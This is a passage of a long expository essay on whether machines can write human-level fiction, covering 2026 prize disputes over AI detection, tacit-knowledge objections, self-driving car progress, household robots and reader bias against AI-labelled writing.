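A juror who sees "100% AI" can't tell which row applies. The number is not the probability that the writer cheated, and press reports don't always agree on what it means. For the same French novel, KultureGeek's *Goncourt 2026* (2026) gave a Pangram score of 95% for the book as a whole, while La Nación's *La editorial canadiense confirma que Thélyson Orélien usó IA* gave a 100% probability that it contained machine-written text. Both could be right, since it can be certain that a book contains some machine-written text even if not all of it is machine-written.

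Detectors may also make more errors with some writers than with others. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the detectors then available wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Detectors have improved since, but KultureGeek cautions that Pangram's reliability can still vary with a text's language, style and length.

Even a correct flag gives little information about how a person and a model divided the work. A person might invent a story and have a model polish every sentence, or take a plot from a model and write every sentence alone. A detector would be more likely to flag the first story, though a reader might think its writer was more of an author. In WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*, one of the writers whom Pangram flagged in 2026 complained that the program had credited AI with material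 that was revised or added during editing.

### Two prizes that stood

In May 2026 the British literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Readers soon said that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, read as if AI had written it. The AI detector Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated, according to The Indian Express's *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). Pangram also flagged all of the Maltese winner's story and part of the Indian winner's. A scientist at Pangram said the company had found nothing like this in the prize's earlier winners.

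*Granta* also asked Claude, which answered that a human had almost certainly not produced the story unaided. This added little evidence, because a general chatbot's opinion has no measured error rate. The magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes her as adding, "perhaps we never will know".

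Nazir denied the allegation. He said that a chronic illness makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates to his phone and makes light corrections. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, time-stamped files and notes. It said in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it was satisfied none of them had used AI to write their stories. At the end of June it made Nazir the overall winner. The foundation had considered detection software but decided that a score could only be an indication, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026). *Granta* ended its 14-year partnership with the prize anyway. The foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 competition until January to strengthen its safeguards, as The Lagos Review's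 *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reports.

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute. On 6 October it went to the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza for "The Blue Fighter", about a family that falls into poverty after the father quits his job to build fish tanks. Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the program Pangram had rated the story as AI-generated. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged everything except some lines quoted from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn on his own family's life.

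The prize opened a review on 11 October and closed it a month later. According to the statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the review included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also examined the metadata of his drafts, the information that a file stores about its history. The drafts were four Word documents, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands.

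Vara told the BBC that Pangram had rated every earlier Caine winner she tested as fully human (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*). If Pangram regularly mistook African literary English for machine prose, it should have flagged more of those winners, but a few clean results can't rule out a mistake about one story. Some African writers replied that such accusations fall mainly on writers who are not white. Kundizeza told Africanews that the allegation had cast doubt on his whole body of work (*Zimbabwean author cleared of using AI to write prize-winning story*, 2026).

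Drafts are stronger evidence than a score because they show how a particular text was written. They can't rule out copying from a machine, since anyone can retype words from a screen, but that is true of every writer and is no reason to suspect those who have shown their files. The public evidence favours Nazir and Kundizeza, so neither story can serve as an example of a machine winning a prize.

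### A novel with traces in its files

In the third case, an examination of the drafts had the opposite result. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") follows a Haitian history teacher who flees Port-au-Prince and travels north through the Americas. Boréal published it in Quebec in March 2026, and Grasset in France in August. Delo's *Književni škandal, ki je postal reklama za roman* reports that Boréal sold the translation rights in more than twenty countries.

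Reviewers were enthusiastic about the book. *L'affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise* (Crouzet, 2026) collects their praise, including that of a critic in *Le Figaro* who found the language breathtaking. It also mentions a dissenting reader who, before any public accusation, compared the chapter endings to bad LinkedIn posts written with ChatGPT.

On 21 September the book won the novel prize of Fnac, a French chain that sells books and electronics. The jury was 400 Fnac booksellers and 400 Fnac members, and the novel had already sold 31,914 copies, according to Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026). Solym (2026) reported French sales of 83,713 by 11 October, and La Nación put them above 100,000 later that month.

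The accusation came from an anonymous account on X called Balance ton Claude (roughly, "report your Claude"). Detectors disagreed sharply about the novel, according to 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026), and both publishers defended Orélien. On 25 September the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's leading literary prize, removed the book from its list. It said the novel was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI, and also cited plagiarism in Orélien's older writings. Two days earlier, the academy's president had said that he liked the book very much and had never suspected AI while reading it (Bouhadjera, *Le prix Goncourt exclut le roman de Thélyson Orélien*, 2026).

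Boréal then gathered the working versions of the novel and paid outside specialists to analyse them. They found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files. On 21 October the publisher ended its relationship with Orélien and said that it would not reprint the book. It admitted that it did not know how much AI had contributed to the novel and would probably never find out. It said it acted because it had lost trust in Orélien, who had repeatedly assured it that he had not used AI to create the book.

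Orélien has acknowledged the plagiarism in his earlier articles and poems. He has also acknowledged using AI, but only for historical research, and Solym adds that he used digital tools for translation. He maintains that no machine wrote any of the novel's sentences or devised its structure, and he has called the accusations racist.

If the specialists are right about the metadata, AI software handled some of the files. It may have written chapters, or it may only have translated a paragraph or corrected the spelling. The academy's much stronger claim rests on analyses of the text, and no one has published a record of Orélien's prompts and drafts that would confirm or refute it. The old plagiarism makes some readers less willing to believe him, but it is not evidence that a machine wrote this book.

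The response has gone beyond what the evidence shows. The Renaudot, another leading French prize, also dropped the novel. Fnac said it would consult representatives of its jury. It had not withdrawn its prize by 23 October.

### Withdrawals and new rules

Publishers have also acted on suspicion. According to Gefen's *Qui a écrit ce roman ?*, Orbit, an imprint of Hachette, withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after a *New York Times* investigation described it as AI-generated. The withdrawal doesn't establish whether AI wrote any of the book, or how much. Gefen notes that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns publishers never to pull a book because of an AI detector alone.

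Some novelists have revealed, deliberately or not, that they used AI in their published fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novel published with a prompt still in the text, asking a model to emulate another writer. Philippe Jaenada, who won the 2026 Goncourt with *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, says he used AI three times for the book. Gary (2026), in *Prix littéraires*, reports that by Jaenada's account only half a sentence of the output appears in the novel, as a deliberate wink to the reader. That is too little to show whether a machine could write a novel.

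The Académie Goncourt plans to change its rules by the end of the year to exclude works made with the help of AI, according to WebTimeMedias' *Livres : Philippe Jaenada décroche le Goncourt, l'IA bouscule la rentrée* (2026). Interpreted strictly, such a rule would have excluded the novel that had just won its prize. The Caine Prize will require declarations about AI from publishers and shortlisted writers.

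Three French technology entrepreneurs have instead founded the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction in French that a person has written together with AI. Entries close on 30 November, and the prize will be awarded in mid-December, according to News.at. The economist and author Jacques Attali will chair the prize. The winner will be open about using AI, as most of the disputed authors of 2026 could not be, but readers will again have to guess what the person and the AI each contributed.

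### Dating the arrival

By October 2025 at the latest, machines could match trained writers on short passages when given a plot, an author to imitate and fine-tuning on that author's books. The ability may have been within reach earlier, because the model that was fine-tuned, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024. OpenAI had not announced any such ability, and it came to light when researchers spent a modest sum looking for it. OpenAI rated GPT-4o below almost nine in ten contestants at competitive programming, so people who expected machines to master code long before literary prose would not have predicted this result.

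It is much harder to date when machines reached human level at writing whole books. Boréal spent about five months editing Orélien's novel and finished in late January 2026, so it must have had a manuscript by about the end of August 2025. If the Académie Goncourt is right about the book, then by that summer a machine, helped by a person and a professional editor, had drafted most of a novel that critics praised and tens of thousands of people bought. If Orélien is right, the reviews and sales are no evidence of what machines can do. The date could differ by years depending on which account is correct.

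Even proof that a machine wrote a prize-winning book would not show that models usually write that well, because a prize picks the best of many entries. If a tenth of the Commonwealth Prize's 7,806 entries came from machines, one winner among them would be the luckiest of some 780 attempts. Sales also depend on promotion. Crouzet argues that the competition for foreign rights had made Orélien's novel an event before it reached the shops, and that reviewers could hardly have called it flat after that.

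The new rules may make it even harder to date the first good machine-written novel. Writers who admit to relying heavily on a machine now risk losing prizes, publishers and readers, and detectors mostly miss fine-tuned prose. The novel could therefore be on sale for years before anyone can show that a machine wrote it. A researcher could avoid this problem by having a model write several complete novels, logging every prompt and human change, and sending the novels to editors and readers alongside new ones by people. The experiment would be slow and fairly expensive, but the researcher could measure the human contribution instead of guessing at it.

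## The objection from tacit knowledge and bodily skill

The fine-tuned models that imitated living novelists learned each style from the novelist's own books. Nobody could have given them the rules of the style, because novelists don't write by rules that they can list. For decades, philosophers and economists saw such skills as a limit on what machines could do. If the limit is real, premise 2 fails for these skills, because no finite amount of capacity is enough.

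### What people know but cannot say

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot state as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was that even a thorough course in the theory of the car doesn't make anyone a skilled driver.

The economist David Autor (2014) argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that this limits automation. A programmer has to understand each step of a task before she can write instructions for it, so she can't automate a task whose steps nobody can state. Autor's examples were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. People still did such tasks, even though he cited an estimate that computation had become at least 1.7 trillion times cheaper, or about forty doublings,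 since it was done by hand. He also mentioned Drum's 2013 warning about robot overlords and asked why they had not appeared.

The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart based their objection on how people become experts. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes a chess beginner who follows rules about controlling the centre and counting pieces. With experience the player notices larger patterns, such as a weak king's side, and eventually the right move simply comes to mind. In a 1998 lecture, Hubert Dreyfus illustrated the same stages with driving, where a proficient driver can feel that the car is going too fast on a ramp. The brothers saw no reason to think that experts still use the beginner's rules, and thought that an expert who goes back to them becomes halting and clumsy. They therefore expected rule-based programs to remain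 worse than the experts whose knowledge they were supposed to contain. In 1997, however, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by calculation, without a master's intuition.

Moravec's paradox, which he described in 1988, is that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* quotes Ken Goldberg, an engineer at Berkeley, calling robots "klutzes," and gives chess as an example. A program can beat a grandmaster, but a robot that reaches for a knight may knock over a row of pawns.

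In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Our ancestors survived by finding food and escaping predators, so hundreds of millions of years of selection refined the parts of the brain that recognise things and navigate. Seeing feels easy only because the brain has so much machinery for it. Arithmetic was useless to our ancestors, so we take minutes and use hundreds of billions of neurons to do a sum that a few hundred neurons, wired for the purpose, could do in milliseconds.

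Moravec's explanation doesn't contradict the argument from chess to the book. He held that *D*, the capacity a task needs, is very large for seeing and moving, but he still expected robots to match people by 2040. Autor's limit applies to the method in which a person writes out the steps. *D* is infinite for that method, as it was for the story programs of the 1970s, but another method might succeed. Dreyfus and his brother made the strongest objection, because they also doubted the most promising alternative.

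### Learning from examples

Machine learning does not need stated rules. Autor gave the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, but that excludes chairs without legs, and a looser definition includes tables. A learning program instead receives thousands of labelled pictures and works out statistically which features go with the label.

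In 2014 researchers disagreed about how far machine learning could go. Some expected it to match people once there was enough computing power and data, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Autor supported the doubters with the example of a traffic cone, which looks somewhat like a chair. To rule it out, a person has to think about what sitting on it would be like. He doubted that a program could learn what chairs are for, however many pictures it received.

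Dreyfus and his brother had recognised the promise of neural networks in 1992, since a network can acquire a skill without anyone having a theory of it. They doubted whether it would apply what it had learned to new cases as a person would. They retold a legend about an army network that learned to detect tanks among trees. It did very well until the researchers took new photographs, and then it failed completely. The researchers had taken all the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers added that two networks can give the same answers on every training example and different answers on everything else. They concluded that a network would need the brain's size and structure, and even a human upbringing, to generalise the way we do.

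Much of this pessimism proved wrong. On ImageNet's photographs, programs went from poor to better than the usual human score in about four years. In 2014, Autor found tools such as Google Translate and voice commands mostly "so-so", two years before Google Translate suddenly improved. Software can now do three of his four examples of tacit skill, at least in part. A phone can name a bird from a photograph, and language models write persuasive paragraphs and propose hypotheses, though the quality of the hypotheses varies. The fourth, breaking an egg, is still difficult for a robot in a kitchen it has never seen. Language models can also explain why a traffic cone would make a bad seat.

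Today's language models have neither a brain's structure nor a childhood, yet they don't disagree wildly about new cases. When models from different companies wrote fiction from the same prompt, their stories were too similar. This is probably because the models learned from much the same enormous body of human writing, whereas the networks of 1992 had few examples to learn from.

Translation and driving are both tacit skills, so tacitness can't explain why software mastered translation so much sooner. The skills that software mastered early had left large records that a computer could read, such as captioned photographs, translated documents and books. Novelists leave such a record too, at least of the finished pages, but nobody has a comparable record of how people move their fingers to crack an egg.

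### From the desert to the city

Driving, Polanyi's example, is the best test case of a tacit skill that machines acquired slowly. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego. According to Moravec, who worked at the institute that built it, the car drove itself more than 95% of the time using a 25-MIPS laptop, which had a tiny fraction of the computing power of a phone today.

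Driving without any human help was much harder. In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of more than 140 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best one got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 several cars completed a 132-mile desert course. A later version of *Rise of the Robots* adds that in 2007 several cars drove for half a day in urban traffic.

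The formula for long tasks shows how this could happen in a year and a half. If a car is equally likely to fail in every mile, it needs a 91% chance of completing each mile to have even odds of lasting seven miles, and a 99.5% chance to have even odds of lasting 132. Someone watching a single mile would have noticed only a modest improvement, but it was enough to take the cars from complete failure to finishing the race.

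Executives then promised self-driving cars by dates that they missed. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

In 2014 Autor compared Google's car to a train on "invisible tracks". The car located itself by comparing its sensor data with maps that engineers had prepared by hand. It could brake for a pedestrian, but when the road differed from the map, such as when a police officer was directing traffic in place of a signal, it prompted its human operator to take over.

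*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, attributes the delay in driverless cars to situations that engineers couldn't fully list beforehand. Some were foreseeable, such as black ice, faded lane markings and fire hoses across the road. But probably few people expected pranksters to stop the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or a Cruise car to get stuck in wet concrete at a construction site. Engineers also had to solve some problems before they could encounter others. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and a car that stops for every plastic bag won't cover enough miles to encounter many fire engines. Each success revealed more of the task, so the estimated distance to the goal grew as the cars improved.

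Human drivers also set a higher standard than the races did. In the areas where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. That is 2,000 times the length of the 2005 course, or about eleven doublings. METR estimates that the length of drive Tesla's system can manage doubles every 20 months. At that pace, eleven doublings take about 18 years, so a system that could finish the 2005 course would have reached the human standard in early 2024.

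The calculation matches what happened partly by luck, because getting stuck in the desert is a different kind of failure from injuring someone. But it shows that cars could have improved steadily and still taken this long. To be finished, they needed to get about 99.9996% of miles right. In the 2005 race they got 99.5% right, which led people who saw it to think the cars were nearly finished.

It also shows that misjudging a task's difficulty can matter a great deal when growth is slow. If progress doubles every 20 months, underestimating the difficulty by a factor of a thousand makes a forecast almost 17 years too early, compared with about four years at the recent growth rate of training compute.

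### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, now runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Its fleet is still small. Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

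Extrapolating from these numbers is also risky. Weekly rides doubled about every five months between 2023 and 2025, and eWeek wrote that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if that continued. Several months after that date, the company still reported only "more than 500,000."

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table shows approximate crash counts calculated from Waymo's figures, regardless of who was at fault.

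| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The gap in serious crashes is too large to be chance. With only three observed, the expected number over that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still far below 58. Waymo took the human figures from police records. To make the comparison fairer, it left out freeways and adjusted for its cars spending more time in some parts of a city than others. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

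Waymo chose these methods itself, though it publishes the data so that others can check the result. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would compare better with Waymo than the table suggests. Even so, a machine that only just matched people would be unlikely to produce differences this large, so Waymo has very probably passed the average driver on city streets in its service areas.

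Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48%. Robotaxis may not be able to reduce these much further on their own, because other drivers can run into them from behind.

Waymo's cars still need human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the California regulator's figures for July to September 2026. Staff helped a car remotely 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The company had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months before it began returning to them at the end of July. Collisions, including even the slightest contact, fell from about ten per million miles in the previous quarter to six, while the rate of remote help stayed the same.

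So Autor's picture of invisible tracks is still partly right. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Tampa the next day, whereas Waymo opens one bounded area after another. But Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and within those areas cars now drive themselves as a commercial service, having learned much of the skill from recorded driving.

### Robots in warehouses and homes

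Manual work has changed much less. In 1999 Moravec predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots would do almost any simple chore, including dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. He was right about small robot vacuum cleaners, which were on sale within a few years, but the general household robot had not arrived by 2026. Respondents to Grace's surveys were similarly optimistic about folding laundry.

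Warehouses avoided the problem by changing the work. Autor described a system from Kiva, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, in which robots slid under whole racks of shelves and carried them across a flat floor to a worker. The worker picked up and packed the object that a laser pointer indicated, so the robots never had to handle the goods. Autor called this environmental control, meaning that engineers simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs the human skill. Car factories do the same, which is why robots install windscreens on an assembly line while people replace broken ones at the roadside.

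A home can't be simplified so easily, and programs still do badly at chores even after training on demonstrations of them. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, a contest in simulated homes, the winning program earned about 26% of the available credit on 50 household tasks, although the organisers had supplied about 200 demonstrations of each. The best programs have probably improved since then, but real homes also have slippery objects, pets and children that the demonstrations didn't include.

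A household robot's average success rate on single tasks also makes it look closer to useful than it is. Suppose a robot handles 50 objects a day. At 90% success it makes five mistakes a day, at 99% one every two days, at 99.9% one every 20 days, and at 99.99% one every 200 days. Moravec found that customers wanted at least six months of reliable work, and regularly rejected industrial robots that worked perfectly for a month and then rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. By that standard, only the 99.99% robot is acceptable, though all four might look impressive in a short demonstration.

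Some robots of the 1990s ran for years without a fault, but only on routes that specialists had prepared. The robots' makers fixed the most common failure, which exposed a rarer one, and then fixed that. Robots that found their own way around an office ran for days before getting lost.

### Why practice is slow and mistakes are expensive

A robot needs recordings of movements, preferably with the forces involved, and somebody has to make them by guiding a robot through the task. Simulated practice takes little human effort and works well for walking, but a wet cloth or a tangled cable is harder to simulate accurately.

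Cars had an advantage over household robots because a car that drives itself badly is still useful with a person at the wheel. It can collect data on every trip, and the driver corrects its mistakes. A household robot that drops one plate in ten is worse than no robot, so few people will pay to have one at home while it learns, and companies must pay for the practice themselves.

Faster computers also don't speed up real-world trials. American drivers are involved in about one death per 80 million miles on average. An operator would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its driverless fleet does better. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, so it reached 240 million only that spring. A larger fleet can shorten such a trial, but a major change to the software or the car weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

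When a driverless car or a robot lifting a patient out of bed makes a mistake, it can also do harm that can't be undone, whereas a publisher can discard a bad manuscript. If only one in ten of a machine's manuscripts were good, ten attempts would still produce at least one good book 65% of the time, and the failures would injure nobody. Someone would have to read all ten, but a machine could start producing good books at a level of reliability that would be disastrous on the road. The slow arrival of driverless cars is therefore a poor guide to how long good machine-written books will take.

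### Refutation or flat stretch?

Self-driving cars refute the claim that machines can't acquire tacit skills, but they don't support premise 4 because, as in chess, there was no long stretch of complete incompetence. Navlab V could already do most of the driving on a highway in 1995, and cars then spent another 25 years within the human range before members of the public could ride in one with an empty driver's seat.

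Yet to the public, driverless cars seemed to arrive suddenly, much as Drum would have predicted. In 2013 he had listed them among the weak examples of AI that fail to impress anyone. Ten years later, *The AI Progress Paradox* could still reasonably say that they were not ready for wide use, but over the next two years Waymo's rides increased 25-fold. Steady progress in reliability produced almost no service for decades and then a fast-growing one, because a taxi company saves a driver's wages only when the car no longer needs a driver. A car that needs one for 1% of each trip costs as much to staff as one that needs a driver throughout.

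The failures of household robots so far are consistent with either a long period of little progress before they succeed or a permanent limit. Moravec proposed a test that could distinguish between the two. If computing power is what holds robots back, they should match each animal, and finally people, as computers reach the power of the corresponding brain. If robots still lack some skill after that, brains have an ability that computers don't.

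By his own figures, that test has begun to count against him. He estimated a monkey's brain at five million MIPS, which ordinary personal computers now roughly match. The largest supercomputer has thousands of times the power he estimated for a human brain. But no robot can yet climb, grasp and improvise in an unfamiliar place as a monkey can.

Computing capacity has grown enormously and robots' bodily skill has not kept pace, which weakens premise 3 for bodily skills. But this doesn't show that brains have an ingredient that machines lack. Moravec's estimate of the human brain's capacity may be too low, and Drum's was a hundred times higher. Robots may also have had too little practice, since a monkey begins with what evolution built into it and then spends years using its hands. Or robot hands may not be good enough, though Moravec thought that the mechanical body already was in 1999.

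Researchers could test whether a robot's hands are good enough by having a person operate it by remote control. If she can fold the laundry using the robot's arms and cameras, the hardware is adequate and the problem lies in the program. They could then apply the same kind of test as for books, sending successive robots into homes where none of them had trained and counting how often each one fails or needs help. If the failure rate kept falling as practice data and computing power grew, the present clumsiness would be part of the flat stretch that comes before a sudden rise in ability. If the rate levelled off, that would count against the present method, and if new methods kept levelling off at the same point, that would count against the argument itself.

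The count will be misleading unless it comes from comparable homes. Waymo's rate of remote help was flat between two quarters of 2026, but the company was also returning to freeways and preparing new areas. Its cars may have been handling harder roads with the same amount of help, so the flat rate is not clear evidence that they had reached a limit.

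## The objection that writing needs experience, intention and taste

Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a towel, but people disagree about what would count as success in writing a novel. Some think a machine couldn't really write one, even if every page were excellent.

"Human level" can mean that readers who don't know where a text came from find it as good as a person's, or that the machine also does what an author does, which is to have something to say and decide how to say it. The argument from chess to books concerns only the quality of the text. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov counted even though the machine didn't want to win. Someone can therefore accept the whole forecast and still deny that a machine can be an author. A machine's lack of experience, intention or taste counts against the forecast only if it makes the text worse.

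### Bringsjord's story game

Selmer Bringsjord, co-creator of the story program BRUTUS, made such a claim in *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). He considered chess a poor test because a mindless program could in theory play it perfectly by following every line of play to the end. In his alternative, a computer and a master storyteller receive the same opening sentence. Each writes as literary a story as possible in under 500 words, and the machine wins if a judge can't tell which story is whose. Bringsjord set the word limit because he thought machines would otherwise lose for centuries.

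He expected machines to lose the short game too. He argued that a compelling story requires understanding the characters' inner lives, which in turn requires conscious experience, such as knowing what a lover's touch feels like. He thought no machine would ever have that experience. After seven years and about $750,000 of work on story programs, he concluded that first-rate storytelling would always be "the sole province of human masters". He was more optimistic about chess, and guessed in the same essay that programs would need about ten more years to beat grandmasters in tournament after tournament, which was roughly right.

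In the 2025 fine-tuning study, experts slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to those of trained writers. The passages were about as short as the stories in Bringsjord's game, but the researchers supplied the plot and the human writers were not masters. Still, if Bringsjord was right, the experts should have found the model's passages hollow. Either the model has experiences, which nobody has shown, or a short text can convey an inner life that its producer doesn't have.

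The second explanation is easier to believe. People have written a great deal about their feelings, and a model can learn from it how they describe grief and what grieving people do. Human novelists also depend on other people's reports. In *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, Tolstoy described dying, which he had not experienced. Bringsjord observed that human authors draw on their own consciousness and inferred that any good author must. Hofstadter made a similar inference when he concluded from human players what a chess program would need.

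Bringsjord had better grounds than Hofstadter, because characters' inner lives are part of what a story is about. *StoryScope* also gives him some support. It found that machine stories conveyed emotion through bodily sensations about twice as often as human ones, as we might expect from a writer who knows feelings only from descriptions. But novice human writers may also overuse clenched jaws and racing hearts, so the habit doesn't prove that the problem is a lack of experience.

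### Somebody had to be Orwell

Another objection is that an author must have lived through something to say anything new about it. A post in Science and Culture Today gives the example of George Orwell, who nearly died in the Spanish Civil War, learned there how Stalinists behaved, and drew on this for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to the post, a modern writer might produce something similar with AI, but only because Orwell had already lived through these events and written about them. A writer using AI might also invent an original masterpiece without experience or a model to follow, but the post describes this as unlikely.

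However, authors can draw on experiences they have only read about. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*. Orwell published his account of the Spanish Civil War in 1938, so a language model can learn from it as Crane learned from other people's accounts of war.

The objection is stronger where no record exists. If nobody has described life in a particular prison, a model can only guess at it from accounts of other prisons, and more computing power won't supply the missing details. But a former prisoner could describe it to the model, as people have long told their stories to ghostwriters. The objection therefore limits the subjects a machine can write about unaided, but doesn't show that it would write poorly about the many subjects people have already documented.

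### Ten thousand small decisions

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in the *New Yorker* in August 2024 that AI isn't going to make art. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that he considers art a concentrated form of intention. In his view, an author makes a decision about every sentence, whereas generative AI dilutes intention by turning a small input into a large output. He thinks having an idea for a book doesn't make someone its author, just as having an idea for a flying car doesn't make someone its inventor.

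A rough calculation supports him. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English prose carries about one bit of information per letter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel contains about 600,000 bits and a 100-word prompt about 600. Suppose the user also has the machine write 16 drafts of each of the novel's 200 passages and picks the best. Each choice adds four bits, so the 200 choices add 800. After reading 3,200 drafts, the user has determined less than a quarter of one percent of the novel. The rest comes from chance and from habits the model learned from other writers, which may be one reason machine stories are so alike.

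This counts every choice equally, although deciding who the murderer is matters more than placing a comma. A photographer doesn't choose the position of each leaf either, and Chiang himself treats Ansel Adams as the creator of his photographs. Chiang also accepts some outside sources of decisions. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, and Chiang doesn't object because Dick still wrote the book himself and the coins didn't make him faster. But in Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he can't picture a technology that gives more control over them.

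The critic Henry Oliver had also argued that AI was not producing great art. But in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) disputes that the technology itself rules out good art, and considers the machines' slow artistic progress a mystery. Chiang's argument shows at most that the person who types the prompt is not the author, which has little bearing on how good the text is. No person chose Deep Blue's moves during its match with Kasparov, but the moves were still good.

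Chiang's position is mainly about the second meaning of "human level", as one of his thought experiments shows. He imagines a machine that produces a new and profoundly moving picture whenever someone presses a button. He doubts that anyone could be enraptured by every picture, because knowing that the supply is endless would make each one seem disposable. The pictures would seem disposable even if no measurement could distinguish them from those in a museum. He concludes that part of the value of art comes from knowing how it was made.

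### The same text with another label

Researchers can test a modest version of this by showing people the same text with different labels. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did so in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. All the samples were written by ChatGPT, but participants who believed AI had written or helped write a text rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj stresses that the experiments don't measure the quality of AI writing, since the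 text was the same under both labels.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label among 254 readers of 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The average with the AI label was about 4% lower than with a human name, close to the 6.2% in the larger study, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

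The label had a far larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated 148 minutes of writing and revision when it was labeled as human and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI. Under every label, readers who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more. This fits Chiang's view that people care how a work came about, but enjoying a story may also lead readers to assume it took longer to write.

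Ratings don't always predict what people will do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the first part of a GPT-4 story written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half were left to believe that Brown had written it, while the others learned that ChatGPT had. The AI label lowered ratings of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations. But before rating the story, readers had said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, which could easily be chance. More than a third said they would pay more for human writing, but even their offers hardly depended on the label. All the participants had already started the story, so the result may not apply to a customer choosing a novel in a shop.

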